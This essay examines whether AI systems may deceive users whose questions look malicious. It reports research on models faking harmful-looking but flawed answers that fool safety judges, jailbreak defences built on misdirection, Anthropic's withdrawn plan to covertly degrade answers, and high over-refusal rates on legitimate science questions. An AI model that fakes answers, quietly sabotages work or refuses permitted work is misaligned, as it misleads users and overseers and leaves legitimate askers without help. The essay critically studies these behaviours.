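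This exercise could in principle recommend lying. The charity's formula is a version of it, and lying comes out ahead in some rows of that table. But the honesty rule excludes lying before the options are compared, so Claude chooses between helping, helping in part and declining.

Anthropic holds Claude to a stricter standard of honesty than most people hold each other to, for two reasons. As AI systems become more capable, people will depend more on what the systems tell them. And because Claude talks to so many people, a lie that looks justified in one conversation can damage trust in all the others.

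OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes a similar document called the Model Spec and revised it on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the five values. One is "honesty and transparency", which OpenAI takes to mean being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A system that secretly spoils an answer isn't truthful about what it does. Another value is strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, which a false answer weakens.

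OpenAI has long told its models to give people the benefit of the doubt. The first Model Spec, in 2024, used the example of someone who says he owns a small shop and wants to know which shoplifting methods to look out for. He might be a thief, but OpenAI thought the model should believe him, because refusing to help honest shopkeepers would be worse than helping a thief who could easily find the methods elsewhere.

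According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI also moved in September 2025 to "safe completion", in which the model gives as much help as it safely can instead of simply refusing. The aim was to make responses near a safety boundary more transparent and more helpful. But a partial answer can mislead a reader who takes it for a complete one, so the model has to make clear that it has left something out.

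In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version much like the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. A suspicious question from someone who is probably innocent is one such case.

Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models on 14 September 2026 but is not yet using it in training. Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, explains that the code ranks above the instructions of businesses that build on the models, which rank above users' preferences. Under the code, models must not hide information from human auditors or obscure the record of what they have done, and they must fail at a task if succeeding would mean seriously violating the code.

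These rules protect the people who supervise a model. Someone could accept them and still hold the exception view, as long as every false answer appeared in a record that auditors could read. The rule about failing is more useful to defenders of the strict view because it treats an unfinished task as acceptable, and much of the pressure to mislead people comes from the feeling that the system must produce something.

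### What a refusal tells an attacker

Computer security researchers have worked out the exception view in the most detail. They are mainly concerned with *jailbreaks*, messages written to get an AI system past its safety rules.

*HoneyTrap* (2026) describes a defence that answers ordinary questions clearly and usefully. Once it identifies a user as hostile, it delays, answers vaguely or misdirects him, and it becomes more deceptive as the attack goes on. The aim is to waste attackers' time and resources.

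*Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* (2025) proposes a defence against attackers who keep rewording a failed request until it works. Since a refusal shows the attacker that he needs to try again, the defence produces a harmless reply that looks harmful, so he thinks he has succeeded and stops.

A refusal shows a malicious asker that his attempt failed. Suppose a filter catches 95% of his attempts, he tries twenty times, and the filter's mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one attempt gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the other attempts produced refusals, he knows which answer is real. If they produced plausible falsehoods, he has twenty answers and has to work out which one to trust. This argument for misleading him is better than most, because it doesn't require him to believe any particular lie.

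The lies have to differ from one another. If nineteen attempts give the same wrong figure and one gives another, the asker can guess which to try. A human liar can remember what she said last time, but an AI system often starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones. The asker may also be able to check the answers against a textbook or another company's system.

A developer can also respond to twenty disguised attempts without lying, by closing the account or by no longer answering anything on that subject after the third attempt. The benefit of lying is only what it adds to those measures.

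The security researchers have better evidence than the charity did. The charity's filter had to judge a person by one message, while the researchers can judge him by his repeated attempts to get round the rules. Such attempts are easy to avoid, so they are much closer to one of Bolinger's signals than a question is. Still, some of the people who make them are harmless, such as students, curious users and professional testers.

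The two defences also cause different false beliefs. The defence in *Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* mostly deceives the attacker about whether his attack has worked. A curious student who falls for this wastes time on a useless reply. Misdirection like that in *HoneyTrap* could give him false beliefs about the world, which he might act on or repeat. If the exception view is ever right about ordinary misuse, it is most likely right about the first kind of deception.

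But this is some way from the exception view as I would expect most people to understand it.

 They have in mind a question about a weapon or a poison, where the false content itself has to do the protecting.

### What innocent people do with a false answer

People worried about safety often ask the same questions as people planning harm, so a lie meant to stop a wrongdoer can hurt someone else. Suppose someone asks an AI system how many of a certain tablet would kill a person, and the system suspects a poisoning. If it understates the lethal dose, a poisoner who believes the figure will use too little, and a parent whose child has swallowed a few tablets will be frightened and call for help. But a patient who has just taken his normal prescription may think he is dying, and a woman caring for her father may cut back on a medicine he needs. If the system overstates the dose, the parent may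 not call at all.

A refusal would also be a poor answer to the parent, but she would know that she still needed an answer. The best response is probably the number of a poisons helpline, which helps her and is useless to the poisoner. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) included a commitment that people should have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information. A developer can't keep that commitment if its system sometimes falsifies such information.

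Degraded answers have the same problem. Suppose a hospital's security engineer asks an AI system for a program to find weak points in the hospital's network. The system mistakes her for an intruder and gives her a program that runs but misses half of the weak points. She reports that the network is safe. If the system had refused, she would have used another tool.

More and more answers also go straight into files, programs and other AI systems without anyone reading them. If the AI refuses, someone is likely to notice because the missing answer stops the work, but a false number looks like any other, and by the time it causes trouble, everyone may have forgotten where it came from.

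### How doubt spreads

If people know that a system sometimes lies to those it suspects, they have some reason to doubt everything it tells them. They can't tell whether it suspects them, so even someone who has done nothing odd can't rule out being lied to.

One reply is that AI systems already make mistakes and sensible users check important answers. If a system is wrong by accident 3% of the time, lying to another 0.1% of askers hardly changes how much anyone should trust it.

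An AI system's lie is harder to catch than an accidental error. People catch errors by asking the question again, asking for the reasoning, or asking whether the system is sure. These methods work because the system is trying to give the right answer. A system that means to mislead someone has to defend its falsehood when he asks a follow-up question, or the deception fails at once. So he can't check the system's answers by questioning it, and has to verify anything important elsewhere.

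The doubt will also be greatest for people whose ordinary work sounds suspicious, such as toxicologists and crime novelists. A toxicologist has to assume that the system flags her far more often than it flags other people.

If an AI system refuses openly and never misleads, users know that whenever it answers, it is at least trying to tell the truth. Letting it mislead suspicious askers takes this valuable assurance away from everyone in order to mislead a few. Defenders of the exception can rightly say that doubt is useful when it makes malicious people hesitate to use a true answer that slips past the filter, but the developer can't make only malicious people doubtful.

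Supervisors also need to be able to trust a model. A comment on the LessWrong post *Claude's new constitution* raises the worry that a model trained to act on its own judgement could always find a complicated reason for a lie. Some staff might then accept the reason, and the company would fail to see that something had gone wrong. The commenter thinks a violation would be much more obvious in a model trained simply to obey.

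The same point supports a rule against lying. If a model may never mislead users, any lie to a user is evidence of a fault. If it may mislead users it judges dangerous, investigators have to decide whether the judgement was reasonable, often relying on the model's own account of its reasons.

### Staged appearances

An AI system judges people mostly by text, and text is easy to fake. Suppose Sam's sister uses an AI assistant that reads her email. Someone who dislikes her sends her a series of messages that make it look as if the two of them are planning to poison her father. She deletes them as spam. A week later she asks the assistant which of her father's medicines shouldn't be taken together. The evidence against her is strong and a life is at stake, so both conditions of the exception view seem satisfied. If the assistant lies to her, her enemy will have used it to put her father in danger.

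Hennis reports that under Microsoft's draft, files, web pages and the output of other tools have no authority by default. This protects the sister against a planted instruction, such as a hidden line telling the assistant to lie to her. But her enemy's emails contain no instructions. They only make her look dangerous, and a system that responds to evidence about users has to take some account of them.

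Her position is worse than Leo's was when the detective mixed him up with someone else, because someone created the misleading evidence about her on purpose. On Ferzan's account, neither she nor Leo has forfeited anything. If the assistant openly refuses, her enemy gains very little. She is annoyed, but she rings the pharmacist and gets a true answer.

People can also make themselves look suspicious on purpose. A malicious person can ask a question in a sinister way when he already knows the answer. If the reply is false, he learns that the system lies and roughly what makes it lie. A journalist could do the same and publish the result, which might be a false statement about a common medicine from a named company's AI system. With millions of users, a secret policy of lying would probably not stay secret for long.

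### When refusing is not enough

Kant's householder had to say yes or no, but hardly anyone can force an AI system to do so. The system can say "I won't help with that" without the risk the householder faced, that the asker would then search the house.

A refusal can still reveal the answer to some questions. Suppose someone describes a method for making a poison and asks only whether it would work. If the system says "no" to bad methods and refuses to comment on good ones, each refusal amounts to a yes. To avoid this, the system has to refuse to assess any such method, good or bad, just as Maya made a habit of refusing every stranger. Innocent people then lose some true and reassuring answers, since a laboratory safety officer can no longer learn from the system that a particular spill is harmless, but they aren't given any false beliefs.

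The strict view is harder to defend when a lie could delay an attack. Suppose a man writes that he is going to kill people at a particular place tonight, and asks how to get in. He has made a plain threat, so he can't complain that the system merely found his question suspicious. A false answer might send him to a locked gate on the far side of the site and give the police another half an hour, whereas a refusal wouldn't delay him.

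Here the exception view looks strong. A defender of the strict view can say that people should take over at this point. The company can alert the police, and officers who deceive one identified suspect answer to superiors and sometimes to judges. This is better than training a model to decide, across millions of conversations, when a threat is serious enough to justify a lie. Many people who write such things are joking, writing fiction or in distress, and some of them would take a false answer as encouragement.

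That reply works if somebody can act in time. If nobody can, following the strict view may lead to deaths that one lie would have prevented, and its defenders have to accept this as a consequence of the rule. They can reasonably expect such cases to be very rare, because the man has to announce his plan and depend on the system for a fact he can't check, and nobody else can be in a position to stop him.

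### Telling users in advance

The notice view is meant to keep the benefits of misleading people without the unfairness. It has no obvious defender in the debate about AI systems and their users, although Bok and Bolinger both make demands that point towards it. Bok demands that liars be able to justify themselves publicly, and Bolinger demands that people be able to know which behaviour would make them lose their protection.

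Some developers may also have to make their policy public if they want their AI systems to mislead anyone. In the 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI said that people should be able to see the important rules and reasons behind its models' behaviour, and promised to tell them about significant changes. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it also promised never to use hidden instructions in ChatGPT to deliberately compromise the model's objectivity. A company that keeps promises like these can't adopt a secret policy of giving false answers.

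Warning users about the policy makes it fairer, and could also secure their consent to being misled. Grotius held that even tacit consent ends the hearer's right. On this view, bluffing doesn't wrong a poker player, because he has tacitly consented to it. A user who has read that the system may give false answers about poisons, and asks about them anyway, has perhaps consented in the same way.

The comparison with poker is weak, though. Poker players want a game with bluffing in it, and they can leave the table. People ask an AI system a question because they want the true answer, and some have nobody else to ask at the time. Someone who uses the system for lack of an alternative has given little consent to being misled.

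A notice that the system may lie protects hardly anyone if it appears in the terms of service. If it appears beside the answer ("this reply may be deliberately false"), everyone affected will see it, but nobody, including the malicious person, can rely on the reply. This has the same effect as refusing to answer, but is longer and more confusing.

An intermediate policy is to warn people at the start of any conversation about dangerous chemicals that the system may mislead them. This would still hinder malicious people somewhat, because they would have to check everything they were told. But innocent people would have to check as well. If one asker in a thousand is malicious and each check takes an hour, innocent people will spend 999 hours checking for every hour a malicious person spends.

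*Being honest with AIs*, which addresses the reverse problem of how people should treat AI systems, argues that an honesty policy is no good if the AI systems it covers can't work out when it applies. The same is true of a policy on when an AI system may lie to its users, but if innocent users can work out when the system might be lying to them, malicious users can too.

Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) proposes that a company mark certain passages and promise not to deceive its AI systems inside them, rather than announce when it might lie. Forethought wants AI systems to be able to believe a company that makes them an honest offer. *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI*, a copy of the draft on another forum, includes the wording of the promise, which has only two exceptions.

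A developer could do something similar for users by guaranteeing its answers on, say, medicines and first aid. This would help the parent and the woman caring for her father, but not the toxicologist, because a system can't guarantee its answers on poisons and also lie about them. Once some answers are guaranteed, a malicious person knows to distrust the rest, so the lies will mainly deceive people who haven't understood the guarantee.

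Advance notice therefore answers the complaint "I had no way of knowing", at least for those who see it. But people whom the filter wrongly flags more often, such as the second-language writers in the charity's case, can still complain that they receive more false answers than anyone else.

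## What AI systems do when a question looks malicious

Some AI models already give deliberately false answers to requests that look malicious, although no developer seems to have planned this. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues, 2026) describes answers that sound harmful but contain subtle mistakes or would be harmless in practice. For instance, someone who asks for a poison might receive a professional-looking recipe for something harmless.

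### A choice between lying, refusing and helping

According to a summary of *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, the researchers tested more than 80 models on ClearHarm, a set of clearly harmful requests. They told each model that it couldn't be honest, helpful and harmless all at once, so it had to give one up by faking an answer, refusing or really helping. The instructions included an example of each option and balanced arguments for them. The model then wrote out its reasoning, named its choice and answered.

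Many of the most advanced models chose to fake an answer when they could have refused. Results varied a lot, even between models from the same company. xAI's Grok 3 almost never chose the fake answer, while Grok 3 mini and Grok 4 chose it very often. More capable models were not reliably more willing to lie (the correlation was 0.21 across 41 models, which could easily be chance). The researchers found that training methods, reasoning before answering and a general tendency to lie did not explain the differences either.

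It's unclear how far these results apply to ordinary conversations, where users don't give the model a list of possible responses that includes lying. A model that picks the fake answer from a list might refuse the same request without one, so we can't infer from these results how often people outside a laboratory receive fake answers.

### Deliberate falsehoods and honest mistakes

A useless recipe might only mean that the model is bad at chemistry. The forced choice partly addresses this problem, because the model writes that it will fake the answer before it does so. For a stronger test, the researchers used maths problems, whose answers are easy to check. They rewrote the same problems with a harmful theme (EvilMath) and a harmless theme (UnicornMath).

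In a made-up example, one version of a question asks how many trips a burglar needs to carry off 45 paintings, three at a time, and the other asks the same about a museum porter. A model that gets the porter right and the burglar wrong can divide 45 by three. Either it got the burglar answer wrong on purpose or the mention of a crime somehow caused a mistake.

Another experiment makes the second explanation less likely. The researchers found a direction in a model's internal activity that is associated with dishonesty, and pushed the activity towards or away from dishonesty while the model answered. Without any push, about 52% of the answers on EvilMath were wrong in this suspicious way. Pushing towards dishonesty raised that to 96%, and pushing towards honesty cut it to 5%, so the model could usually do the sums.

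### Why readers miss the lies and probes catch them

AI companies often measure how well a model resists misuse by having a second AI system, called a *judge*, decide whether its answers are harmful. Researchers told models to write answers that looked harmful but were safe and deliberately flawed, removed any plain refusals, and showed the rest to eight widely used judges. The judges mistook the fakes for real harmful answers, and more capable models wrote more convincing fakes. Even StrongReject and HarmScore, two judging methods meant to check whether an answer would be useful to a criminal, made this mistake. A judge called LlamaGuard did best, but only because it often fails to recognise harmful text.

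The judges failed because the lie is in the chemistry, and a reader who can't check the chemistry sees only a confident recipe. People without training had the same trouble, and so would an innocent person who received one of these answers.

Checking answers is slow even for experts. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SciHazard*, had three doctoral candidates rate answers to 173 high-risk scientific questions. Each answer took 1.47 hours on average, plus more than half an hour for each round of review. The researchers also built an automatic judge that looks up an answer's technical claims online and in specialist databases. It agreed with the experts much better than a judge that only reads the answer. But this kind of judge measures whether instructions would work, so it can't distinguish deliberate falsehoods from mistakes.

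Panfilov and colleagues had more success with probes, small statistical classifiers that use a model's internal activity instead of its words. They trained a probe on pairs of examples in which a model handles the same fact honestly and dishonestly, then averaged its dishonesty scores across the parts of each new answer. On three open models with about 32 billion parameters each, the probes flagged 99.6% to 100% of the fake answers and wrongly flagged 0.5% to 4.8% of answers to ordinary, harmless prompts.

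Those figures probably overstate how well the probes detect lies. The fake answers were about crimes and the harmless ones weren't, so a probe could score well partly by detecting the subject. EvilMath is a fairer test because both its right and wrong answers have a harmful theme. F1 measures, from 0 to 1, how well a detector catches lies without raising false alarms. On EvilMath, the probes' F1 scores were above 0.75 on the larger models, but the probes failed on the small ones and averaged 0.49 overall. GPT-5, reading the models' written reasoning, averaged 0.47.

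Rare lies would be hard to count even with a very good probe, because most of its alarms would be false, just as most of the people the charity's filter flagged were innocent. Using a probe also requires access to the model's internals, which the person who asked the question doesn't have.

The study included no innocent people with suspicious questions. The ClearHarm requests are harmful by design, and the ordinary prompts were used to test the probes. Someone like the toxicologist falls between the two groups, so we don't know whether a model that would fake a recipe for a poisoner would also fake an answer for her. The researchers warn that the lying could spread to other subjects. They raise this while discussing its possible use as a trap for attackers, in which the probes classified 96% of one model's outputs as fakes.

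### Whether newer models still do it

Newer models mostly seem to refuse openly. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (August 2026) sorted models' responses to requests they might decline. The models complied fully 17% of the time and partly 4% of the time. Of the refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason and 23% gave no reason. Claude Opus 4.6 gave ethical reasons 92% of the time, while the older GPT-4o refused without giving a reason 92% of the time.

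This is fairly reassuring, but it can't rule out fake answers. A good fake looks like compliance, so some of that 21% could be fake. The judges have this problem, as does anyone else who sorts answers by reading them.

Training can also push a model towards answers that only look helpful. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (September 2026) describes models trained to avoid the internal activity that goes with harmful answers. The models gave fewer harmful answers, but at most 1% of their responses were explicit refusals. Many of the rest were broken text, some redirected the request to something harmless without saying so, and some appeared to comply but contained no usable instructions.

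That last kind may contain no false statements, but it is a degraded answer if the user takes it for a real attempt. When the researchers also used the method against dishonesty, the answers stayed coherent and became more honest. The models challenged false assumptions in the questions or admitted things that the original model had concealed. So it matters what developers train against, and a developer who only checks for harmful answers could produce a misleading model without noticing.

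AI systems may also give deceptive answers to ordinary questions, for reasons unrelated to suspicion. Wu et al. (2026), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, tested 16 leading models on harmless prompts. They measured whether a model leaned towards a hidden objective and whether its answers conflicted with what it appeared to believe. For most models, both problems got worse as the tasks got harder, and larger models weren't always better. An estimate of how many lies suspicion causes would have to subtract the ones that happen anyway.

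### How often harmless questions look malicious

Researchers have measured wrongful suspicion much more thoroughly than deception, though mostly by counting blocked questions and refusals. The measured rate varies widely with the kind of question.

The best filters rarely flag everyday questions by mistake. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) describes a research filter called HERALD, which wrongly flags fewer than 1.5% of harmless prompts on average across seven sets. It flags no school maths or code, but it flags between 3% and 6% of a set of general instructions.

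Refusal rates are far higher for people whose work involves dangerous things. Li and colleagues wrote 600 legitimate science questions that use the same alarming words as harmful ones but ask about defence, detection or emergency response. *RefusalBench* sorts biology questions into benign, borderline and "dual-use" research (research that could also help someone cause harm).

| Type of question | Model or filter | Share blocked or refused |
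|---|---|---|
| School maths and code (*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*) | HERALD | 0% |
| General instructions (*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*) | HERALD | 3–6% |
| Benign biology (*RefusalBench*) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4% |
| Benign biology (*RefusalBench*) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32% |
| Borderline biology (*RefusalBench*) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3% |
| Borderline biology (*RefusalBench*) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
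| Safety science in alarming words (Li and colleagues) | GPT-5.4 | 26.0% |
| Safety science in alarming words (Li and colleagues) | DeepSeek-R1 | 54.7% |
| Safety science in alarming words (Li and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.8% |

The charity's filter in the earlier example wrongly flagged 1% of innocent people. That rate is realistic for the general public but far too optimistic for biologists. These questions are deliberately awkward, so the figures don't measure how often a typical scientist gets a refusal. But they do suggest that if a developer kept the same threshold and replaced refusals with false answers, about 449 of the 600 legitimate safety questions would get false answers at Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate.

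Developers' own figures can look much better because they come from tests with different questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a report on the models' safety and abilities, gives very low refusal rates for harmless prompts related to its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. Refusal rates for harmless biology prompts could still be high.

Some standalone filters do worse than the models. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 filters and found that the ShieldGemma filters and LlamaGuard-2 blocked large amounts of safe content. Even the best filters did not reliably stop some disguised attacks. A filter can therefore block innocent people who write plainly while missing a determined attacker.

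### The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

The clearest documented case of a company secretly weakening answers involves Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public on 9 June 2026 with several new safeguards. If a request seemed to involve dangerous work in cybersecurity or biology, a less powerful model answered and the user saw a notice. But for requests about building the most advanced AI models, Anthropic deliberately made Fable itself perform worse without telling anyone.

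Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, reproduces the original passage from the system card, according to which these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Mowshowitz quotes more of it in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic planned to limit the model by changing the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity, or applying light retraining. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations, and added that Claude would "still respond helpfully".

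So Anthropic planned to give degraded answers, which its own published rules for Claude forbid, rather than false ones. The suspected wrongdoing was also much milder than murder. Anthropic worried about speeding up other companies that might build equally risky models with weaker safeguards, and its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models.

Researchers found the passage within hours, and *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports the reaction. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called the secrecy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, joked that Claude would become "a bit dumb" when someone working on Alzheimer's disease reached the AI part of the problem.

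Anthropic reversed the policy the next day. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes its explanation. The company had reasoned that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. A hidden safeguard could be targeted more narrowly, which would let Anthropic release the model quickly "with very few false positives". Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Flagged requests would now go visibly to an older model, Opus 4.8.

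A spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined its filters. Openness may therefore have meant wrongly flagging more people, which is a better argument for secrecy than it may seem. But someone who sees the notice can turn to another tool, as the hospital's security engineer would have done after a refusal.

Secrecy also makes the estimate of "very few false positives" hard to check, because users can't report a mistake they can't see. When the safeguards are visible, people complain at once, and the developer learns where the filter goes wrong. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, soon described Fable's safeguards as "a little too trigger-happy".

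Nobody seems to have shown that a particular innocent person received a weakened answer. The researchers Goldman quotes objected to the policy, but none describes an answer it had weakened. That isn't surprising, since the company meant the change to be invisible and dropped the secrecy so soon. If the company's estimate was right, the change would have affected about 300 requests in every million, but there is no public figure for how many of those came from people who had broken no rule.

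(Goldman also mentions complaints earlier in the year that Anthropic had quietly changed Claude Code, its programming tool, and made it worse. Those complaints were about a general change to the product, not about users it suspected.)

### Visible limits on OpenAI's Codex

OpenAI chose a more open approach for Codex, its programming tool. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced stronger safeguards around the model GPT-5.3-Codex and a pilot programme to give people who defend computer systems more access. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, explains how the safeguards worked that spring. When a filter detected signs of suspicious activity, it sent the request to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at hacking. The user could see a notice of the switch, and the log of each response named the model used. After repeated flags, OpenAI could send all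 requests from that account to the weaker model.

Vaughan points to dozens of reports of false positives. In one complaint on OpenAI's forum, *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a developer of ordinary business software had received a warning that didn't specify which prompt had caused it or which rule applied. The developer was unsure how to continue normal work, such as building login pages and backups.

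OpenAI acknowledges in *Cybersecurity checks* that its filters may occasionally flag legitimate security research. It expects the checks to affect only "a small portion of traffic" but doesn't give a figure. Elsewhere, OpenAI explains that Codex may offer to retry a request with a faster but less capable model, and promises that it "will not silently switch models through this control". The promise covers only that button, but it does protect users from mistaking the weaker model's work for the stronger model's.

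We can't estimate a rate from complaints like these, because it is mainly annoyed people who write in. But these users could complain because they knew something had happened.

### What nobody has counted

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many innocent people receive deliberately false answers because an AI system treats them as suspects. Nor has anyone measured how much these answers harm them.

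The number of innocent people AI systems lie to because their questions look malicious could be close to zero. The models that faked answers in the laboratory were either given a list of options to choose from or told to fake, and the companies' visible safeguards switch to a weaker model without lying to anyone. But the number could also be large among toxicologists and security engineers and still be a tiny share of all users. A survey of ordinary conversations would then miss it.

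Researchers could find out more with existing tests. They could put the 600 legitimate safety questions to current models without mentioning lying as an option, and have experts check every answer. To separate lies from ignorance, they could ask for the same facts in plainer words, much as the maths study compared the burglar with the porter. If each answer took an expert 1.47 hours, checking one model would take about 880 hours. That would be expensive, but a large AI company could easily afford it.

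The harm to users would be harder to measure. A researcher who gets a false figure from an AI system may blame her equipment when her experiment fails, so asking her in a survey whether an AI system had ever lied to her would not reveal the lie. Someone would have to start with the false answers, trace the people who received them and find out what they did next.

Only the developers can easily find out which people their models have lied to. They hold the conversations and can run probes on their own models, which outsiders can't do with a closed system. A company could run a probe over answers to requests that its filter had flagged, have experts check the answers the probe picked out, and contact the people who had received falsehoods. It could then also correct those falsehoods.
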